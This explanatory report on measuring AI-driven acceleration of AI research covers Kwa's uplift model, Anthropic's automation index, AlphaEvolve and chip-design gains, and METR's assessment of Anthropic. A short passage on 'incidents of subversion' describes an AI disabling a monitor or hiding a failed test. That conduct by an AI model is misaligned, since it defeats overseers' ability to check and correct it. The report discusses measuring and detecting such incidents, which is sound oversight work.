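### From eight times the code to labour uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR estimates, starting from the eightfold rise in code, that uplift at Anthropic is plausibly above 2. Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

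Kwa divides a researcher's output into code (C) and everything else (E), such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest version uses the same Cobb-Douglas form as the debate over compute:

research output = C^β × E^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer from the people Kwa asked for a reasonable value. If AI helps only with coding, E stays the same while C rises eightfold, so uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

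This form assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with the constant-elasticity form, in which σ again measures how easily one can replace the other. This version assumes that researchers divide their time so as to produce the most research. For each value of σ, Kwa calculates how much AI must have sped up coding for researchers to produce eight times as much code.

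| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes from row to row because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code and other work are strong complements, extra code is of little use by itself, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code in that time would require AI to make coding enormously faster, which would free many hours for other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

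The eightfold rise is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most double, because researchers would only double that other work even if they spent all their time on it. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would require an implausibly large speedup and leave researchers spending very little time on code.

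The stability of the result is partly luck. If code output has grown by a factor of M, a small move in σ away from 1 changes the logarithm of uplift by about:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is about 7.4 and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output grew thirtyfold, the term would be nearly 30 times as large, and the estimate would depend heavily on σ. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

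The estimate is also much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed but acknowledges is substantially uncertain. In the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift is 4.3 if coding took 70% of the time before AI, exactly 2 if it took a third, and below 2 if it took less. A third seems low for engineers, but not for researchers who mostly design experiments and interpret the results.

AI probably speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with a much smaller speedup for high-stakes work. If each took half of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise in total code means AI made low-stakes coding about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Uplift is then about 2.5, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes Kwa considers plausible.

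The most serious objection is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. With AI allowed, they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. If Claude's code at Anthropic is longer by the same factor, the increase in code, corrected for this, is about 4.4 times instead of 8, and uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

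Kwa answers that wordiness cannot explain most of the recent growth. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, although the newer models, by Kwa's informal account, were not much wordier than the old ones. This is a good argument about the rise from 2.5 to 8, but it does not show how much of the earlier rise to 2.5 came from wordiness. If wordiness accounted for a factor of 2 in that earlier rise, the simplest estimate would fall to 2.

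Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The model largely fails to account for such code because it assumes that people write code only when that is the best use of their time.

Kwa thinks these effects together are unlikely to bring uplift below 2, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The true figure would be higher if AI also speeds up work other than coding. For example, a speedup of 1.3 times in that work would raise the simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. The code data therefore make an uplift of around 2 to 3 plausible, but don't rule out a figure slightly below 2.

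An uplift of this size would not double the pace of research, since compute also matters. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which overall speed rises with labour uplift to the power of 0.55. By this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not, in its view, twice as fast.

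### Work that AI leads

The most direct published measure of automation is Anthropic's index of the share of its research and development that AI leads, meaning work that has reached AL4. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Both figures come from measurements that Anthropic published in September, not from its risk report of 14 August, which covers only February to July according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it. In the risk report, Anthropic says less precisely that Claude writes a "large majority" of the merged code. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but the commentary finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests.

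The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but extrapolating from these two points would be a mistake because a task counts for nothing until it reaches AL4 and then counts in full. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have pushed them all over it at about the same time. The index could then rise much more slowly, even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

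Anthropic weights each task by the working time people spend on it, so a job that takes a week counts for more than one that takes an hour. Claude provides some of the ratings. This would inflate the index if Claude tends to exaggerate what AI contributes, and it could also distort the trend if a newer Claude gives higher ratings than an older one for the same work.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is consistent with a wide range of uplifts. If AI did that share of the work instantly and changed nothing else, the work would take 74% as long as before, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The actual uplift could be much larger, because AI also does big pieces of tasks that people still lead. It could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the tasks that AI leads.

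A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to all measures of AI's share of work, because they ignore how AI changes which work a company takes on. Suppose AI leads 26 of every 100 hours of work, and 20 of those 26 go into tools that nobody would have built before. AI then leads only 6 (7.5%) of the 80 hours spent on work that people used to do. Anthropic could address much of this objection by publishing a second index for a fixed list of tasks that its staff already did in 2024.

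### Interests and silences

Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring, so they have little reason to look for ways their figures might mislead. In *The work now within reach*, a post about why customers might spend more on AI, OpenAI cites the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what its own teams do with agents.

Companies have motives other than sales when they report on automation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its September data on the same holiday weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers from faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In a risk report, a company also has a reason to play down automation, because a high figure could oblige it to take costly precautions. This may partly explain why Anthropic's public essay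 emphasizes an eightfold increase in code, while its risk report emphasizes that research is not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible, but they give very different impressions when read alone.

Other developers reveal much less. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish regular figures on how much of their research is done by AI, though Google DeepMind has described individual successes, such as AlphaEvolve's, and Demis Hassabis has given a rough forecast. Companies with striking figures have more reason to publish them, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be ahead, but a company might also keep quiet to hide a lead from its competitors.

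Chinese developers have published scattered information. Zhipu reports that an agent did most of the work of moving a model to Chinese-made chips, but this account covers a single project. The developers of ZGCM-1 rated the automation of their own work task by task. Their ratings are more detailed than anything OpenAI has published on levels of autonomy, but they cover only one model. Neither source shows how automation at a company changes over time.

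### Measures that would tell more

Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure the extent and effects of automation, and recommend that companies and outside organizations start collecting this data with government support. Three of their proposals would fill gaps in the existing records.

**The capital share of research spending** is the proportion of the research budget that goes to capital, chiefly compute, instead of people. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on its researchers has a capital share of 80%. If agents take over work from people, the share should rise, because the company pays for chips to run the agents instead of paying salaries. But the share also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments. The measure would be much more informative if companies reported the compute that runs research agents separately from the compute that trains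 and tests models. OpenAI's November report already compares the use of agents with labour costs, and Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its compute.

**How researchers spend their time.** Records of working time would show what work people still do as agents take over the rest. If researchers spend less time coding but use the time they save to review agents' code, then review limits the pace, and faster coding agents will not help much. The same records would improve Kwa's estimate. In Kwa's model, the elasticity is 0.5 if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and 1 if they still spend half their time on it. OpenAI covered researchers' use of time in November, so it may now be possible to track it over time.

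**Incidents of subversion** are cases in which an AI system works against the people or controls meant to oversee it, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding a failed test. Measures of output don't capture these incidents, and a company could raise its output by checking its agents less. A falling count of incidents may mean either that agents are behaving better or that the company is noticing less. A company could distinguish the two by planting known violations and recording how many its monitors detect. Anthropic's September measurements include one of how well the company oversees its agents' actions.

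Outside evaluators could check such figures and apply the same definitions at several companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from more than one organization, give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and let them monitor measures like these. Access will not settle every question, however. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's records in October and found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, which left both its researchers and Anthropic's uncertain.

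## AI-made improvements in training systems and chips

Agent-workdays and lines of code measure how much work AI does, while individual improvements can show what that work achieves. Since 2025, several companies have described cases in which AI found a faster way to do a calculation, engineers built it into a training system or a chip, and someone measured the difference. Most of the gains affect a single component, and the company that made the change usually measured the gain itself.

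### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs through repeated variation and selection. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple program that already solves it, along with an evaluator, which is a script that runs any candidate program and returns a score.
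2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and has Google's Gemini models suggest changes. The fast Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies more insightful ones.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The programs go into a database, and an algorithm selects which of them will appear in later prompts.
5. The cycle repeats, and engineers decide whether to use the best result.

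*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Suppose the first program takes 10 seconds and the model suggests five changes. Two of the new programs crash, one gives wrong answers, one takes 11 seconds and one takes 9.6 seconds. The next round builds on the 9.6-second program.

Later systems change the method. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) keeps some programs that differ from the best ones, since an idea that slows a program down at first may make it faster after further changes. It also gives the model error logs and timings as well as a score. *AVO* (2026) replaces the single request for a change with a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that can edit files, run commands and look up documentation. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version developed outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's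 reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

### Gains at Google

The table lists the changes to Google's own systems reported in the 2025 announcement and in a progress report a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A kernel is a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| System | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
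|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling (2025) | The rule for choosing which machine runs a job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| Gemini training kernel (2025) | The division of a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention kernel (2025) | Low-level instructions for GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| TPU circuit (2025) | Unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit | No figure |
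| Cache replacement (2026) | The rule for what to discard from fast memory | Two days' work instead of months |
| Spanner, a database (2026) | Rules for merging stored data | 20% less data written for each request |
| Compiler (2026) | Strategies for optimizing software | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |

All of these figures come from Google. The scheduling rule has the best support, because it had already run in production for more than a year when Google announced it. If Google had a million identical machines, the 0.7% gain would equal the capacity of 7,000 of them. But Google's machines also run search, email and its other services, so only part of the gain goes to AI research.

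A chip's fast memory can't hold very large matrices, so a training kernel has to split them into tiles, and the best split depends on the hardware. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve found a better split without any information about the hardware, just by timing its attempts.

Making this kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the run. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

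Google had to verify that the new version of the TPU circuit still worked correctly before adding it to an upcoming chip. By 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of TPUs, but it has not reported how much this has improved the chips.

Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times as fast to train and run. Google's own gains were probably smaller because its engineers had already spent years optimizing Gemini's training.

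### What a 1% saving is worth

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and uses $5 million of compute a day. A 1% saving ends the run a day early and frees $5 million of compute for other work. As a compute multiplier, the saving is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

Each further saving applies to the time that is left, so after n savings of 1%:

remaining training time = 0.99^n

If each gain cuts the resources needed by 1%, a developer needs about 69 successive gains to double its efficiency, because 0.99^69 is about one half.

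About 70 gains of 1% would double software efficiency, which developers already do in less than a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates, it doubles every 3.6 months, and the 1% gain from the Gemini kernel equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress. If efficiency only triples each year, the gain equals about three days. To supply all of a developer's software progress, a system like AlphaEvolve would have to find between 110 and 230 gains of this size every year, across many different parts of the training system.

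Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. This is a feedback loop, but a very weak one so far. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, 1% more effective compute adds less than 0.1 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Chip design at OpenAI and AMD

OpenAI has used its models to design parts of Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. The company credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out (when a finished design goes to the factory) in nine months (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and call even that extremely fast (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). Neither figure shows how long the work would have taken without AI.

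OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the chip's circuit design in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's findings. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the AI-proposed changes together cut logic area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and about 10% in its matrix unit. Its engineers confirmed the improvements when they tested the manufactured chip.

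OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis to run the firm's own benchmark on Jalapeño. On several open-weight models, the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. This is good evidence that Jalapeño is fast, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI, since people made the main design decisions and built the chip for this one purpose.

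AI also writes software for the chip. On selected parts of an open-weight OpenAI model, AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not apply to the full model.

Jalapeño is an inference chip, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training new models. It could still help research, because research agents need inference and moving customers onto Jalapeño would free other chips. OpenAI planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026, so any benefit has barely started.

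In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI extends the work to chips that other companies sell. Its models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and some designs improved by up to 14% in power, performance and area. These are the electricity a circuit uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it occupies. Engineers consider the three together because they can usually improve one by worsening another, such as by making a circuit faster but larger.

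A single percentage for power, time and area depends on how the three are combined. If the measure multiplies them, a block that uses 5% less power, takes 5% less time and occupies 5% less area improves by about 14%, as does a block that is 14% smaller and otherwise unchanged. The figure is also a maximum for individual blocks, so the whole processor could improve by much less. If the redesigned blocks covered a fifth of the chip and each shrank by 14%, the chip would shrink by less than 3%.

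AMD's use of the results is stronger evidence than the percentage. 凤凰网 reports that AMD put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for future versions. Mistakes in a finished chip are very expensive to fix, so AMD had good reason to check the changes carefully. It also validated smaller, single-digit gains on parts of its next flagship CPU. OpenAI says the graphics work took under five months and would normally take about a year, but that comparison depends on an estimate of what AMD's engineers would have done by themselves.

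### Kernels at Meta and on Nvidia's chips

Meta uses AI to write kernels for the models that select and rank content for its users. Each kind of chip Meta supports, including its own, needs different code. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that production workloads ran 1.25 to 17 times faster and that development time fell from weeks to hours. The results were correct for all 480 combinations of calculation and chip tested. The agents could also write kernels for Meta's own chips, which were absent from the models' training data, once they had the documentation. The ranking models are heavily used, but they are not frontier language models, so these gains are weak evidence of how fast Meta trains those.

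The size of a speedup depends on what it is measured against. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) had an agent write new versions of FlashAttention, the calculation that lets a language model relate the words in a text to each other, for two generations of Nvidia chips. The agent started from slow, general code, but its final versions were only 10% and 7% faster than the best available alternative. On the newer chips, that alternative was Nvidia's own closed-source library in 92 of 124 scenarios. A 7% gain over Nvidia's best code may be harder to achieve than a 17-fold speedup, which probably means that the original code left a lot of room for improvement.

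Pebble, an AI company, used AlphaEvolve to improve an Nvidia planning tool that predicts how fast a model will run on different hardware. The tool had applied the same correction factor to every workload, and Pebble reports that a more flexible formula cut the tool's relative error by 56%.

### A self-improvement loop at MiniMax

Among Chinese developers, MiniMax gives the fullest account of a model improving the system it works in. The company had its M2.7 model work for more than 100 rounds on its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In each round, M2.7 analyzed its failures, changed the code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for generating text and added a check to detect when the agent was stuck in a loop. Its score on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

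This improved how the company used M2.7 without changing the model's parameters. If M2.7 chose its changes using the same tests that produced the final score, some of them may have helped only on those tests, and the real gain may be smaller than the score suggests.

MiniMax also uses M2.7 in training. After researchers define an experiment, the model reads logs, finds faults and adjusts settings. The company estimates that this covers 30–50% of its daily reinforcement learning work. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that both figures are internal and that outsiders lack the details to reproduce them.

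### Anthropic's 800 fixes

In April 2026, Claude made at least 800 fixes for errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. Anthropic says such work is slow for people because they must keep a lot of unfamiliar code in mind.

A company can measure the thousandfold drop in errors automatically. The engineer's estimate of four years' work is less certain but plausible, since it works out to about a day and a quarter per fix.

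How much the drop matters depends on how common the errors were. Customers would have noticed it if one request in a thousand used to fail, but few would have if the rate was one in a million. Either way, more reliable service does not directly make the next model better, so this case is weaker evidence of faster AI progress than a 1% cut in training time, even though the drop is much larger.

### Why the gains cluster where a computer can keep score

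Nearly all of these improvements are to things a computer can test quickly, as in Anthropic's training-code speed test. *Kernel-Smith* says evolutionary search suits kernels because a program can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and time both. Chip designers have similar tools for checking that two circuits behave identically and for estimating their area and power.

The method can also improve a model's design if the model takes little enough compute to train. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. Some changed the architecture in ways that Klarna's engineers say no engineer would have tried. A frontier developer could practically run a search like this only on small models, and the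 best changes it found might not work in a large one.

Writing the evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out what to ask for, because they discovered some requirements only after seeing the first results. The retailer Coolblue, which used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand, had to decide how to weigh the next week against the next month and how heavily to penalize running out of stock.

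### Why successes give no success rate

Published AlphaEvolve successes do not show how often the tool works unless the number of problems it was tried on is also known. Four successes would be a 40% success rate if a company tried it on ten problems, but 0.4% if it tried a thousand. Klarna's 6,000 candidates do not help estimate this rate, because they were all attempts at one problem.

Companies also tend to publish their largest gains. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 a 10% gain in accuracy at the advertising company WPP, but WPP said in July that the gain was 5–10%, depending on the use. OpenAI's 14% and Google's 32.5% are both "up to" figures.

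Google DeepMind has published a success rate for AlphaEvolve in mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. However, the researchers chose problems that suited the method, and nobody has published a comparable figure for training systems or chips. To produce one, a company would need to list every problem it gave its agents over a fixed period, including those where they found nothing, along with the compute and staff time each took.

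## Outside measurements of the pace of progress

AI-made improvements speed up AI progress only if the next models get better sooner. Outsiders can look for that effect by measuring how quickly capability rises from one of a company's finished models to the next, and then asking what caused any change in that pace. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Public data give some support for the estimated doubling but very little for the claim that AI caused most of it.

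### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them measures from its pretraining and reinforcement learning, its analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

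Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it worked from Anthropic's records of their performance. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

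### How METR measured the pace

The public part of the measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. Epoch AI gives the formula it used for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

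*P* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is far above the difficulty of every question gets nearly all of them right, so its results no longer show how capable it is. METR notes that this is increasingly a problem with Anthropic's benchmarks.

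METR placed the models on a timeline. For those that Anthropic never released, it could use the day when most employees gained access. It then compared two rates:

acceleration = AECI points per year since October 2025 / AECI points per year from March 2024 to October 2025

Anthropic's models recently improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which replots METR's graph, gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15.

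The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. If a new model solves a set of problems that every earlier model failed, the earlier failures don't show whether those problems are slightly harder than the old ones or much harder, yet the new model's score depends on how much harder they are. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

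The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason METR gives is that AECI understates Anthropic's earlier progress, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the change. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their scores could distort the comparison.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks and draws on both AECI and evidence that METR could not publish.

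### A jump or a lasting change

A single unusually good model can make a trend look faster for a few months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, analyzes that model's jump in scores and suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than its usual trend would predict. Leaked information described a new tier of models, larger than the company's Opus models. If size caused the jump, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend.

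METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A company can still produce one jump without buying chips any faster, by putting an unusually large share of its compute into one model. But it can't repeat this for long, so the models that follow should improve more slowly.

Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer, unreleased internal models continue the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate only from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, a small difference given the confidence interval, so they are mainly useful as evidence that the faster pace has lasted.

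A mixture of the two explanations also fits. dprkay drew a separate line for the Mythos models and found that a jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. There are too few models to tell which description is right. If dprkay's is, some of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time move to larger models.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later acceleration look larger. If the company's normal rate had been 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, 29 points a year would be a 1.6-fold acceleration.

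### An earlier acceleration without AI researchers

AI progress had already sped up once, before agents could do much research. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. It tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions for later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. This tests whether a curve can forecast, which is harder than fitting existing data.

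On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. They started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on its restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

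These results suggest a simpler explanation for what METR found. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

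This is a serious objection, and METR partly accepts it, judging that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic said much the same in its August risk report, but added that its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. The faster pace has lasted, but that does not prove Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI's models also kept improving quickly after 2024, at first with little help from AI.

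The size of Anthropic's acceleration counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AECI points are equivalent to ECI points, Anthropic was already improving at about that rate before October 2025 and has since doubled that rate. Catching up with OpenAI's methods would not obviously make Anthropic improve so much faster than OpenAI. But nostalgebraist finds that on the ordinary ECI, Anthropic has improved only a bit faster than OpenAI since its acceleration.

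The two indices may use different scales. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which is the opposite of what METR suggests about tuning. Comparing the same Claude models on both indices could help settle this.

Growth in industry-wide figures can also accelerate when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about fourfold in the first year, fivefold in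 the second and more than sixfold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year.

If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of training compute. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% increases its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold, but can then at most double it without more chips. The slowdown had not appeared by November, though the forecast allows until the end of 2027. That month, in a study separate from the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

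### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which it calls a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, and Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic is improving its models only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80% share means that AI speeds up progress by less than a quarter.

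METR reached the guess by weighing possible causes against interviews and internal data. It could rule out faster growth in training compute, but not every other cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

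METR treated the twelvefold labour uplift that Cotra cites as very loose evidence. The figure is the average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused the acceleration, it therefore came mainly from people working with AI.

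METR's strongest reasons for the 80% are not public, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. More than half of what METR found most informative was withheld, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. This evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. For example, if algorithms improved fastest in the parts of training where agents do most of the work, that would support METR's view over nostalgebraist's.

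Outsiders can partly check the pace of progress, because Anthropic's change of slope in late 2025 is visible in the public ECI, but they can't check the 80% figure. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, since a chart of which training methods improved fastest would help a competitor, but outsiders can't verify that every redacted detail was commercially sensitive.

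There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. It had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in public that May, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. And METR says that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

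### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Whether the factor is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters because Anthropic wrote a doubling into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the current version took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

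The other way has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
- AI automation, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

The policy measures the doubling against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second baseline can be much higher. If better reinforcement learning alone had raised the pace to 1.4 times its old level for an extended period in late 2025, Anthropic would need 2.8 times the old pace to meet the threshold, and METR's estimate of 2 would fall well short. Since METR and Anthropic both think causes other than AI help contributed in late 2025, it matters whether those months count as progress without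 significant help from AI.

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was a speedup just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, because a difference of 0.03 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error.

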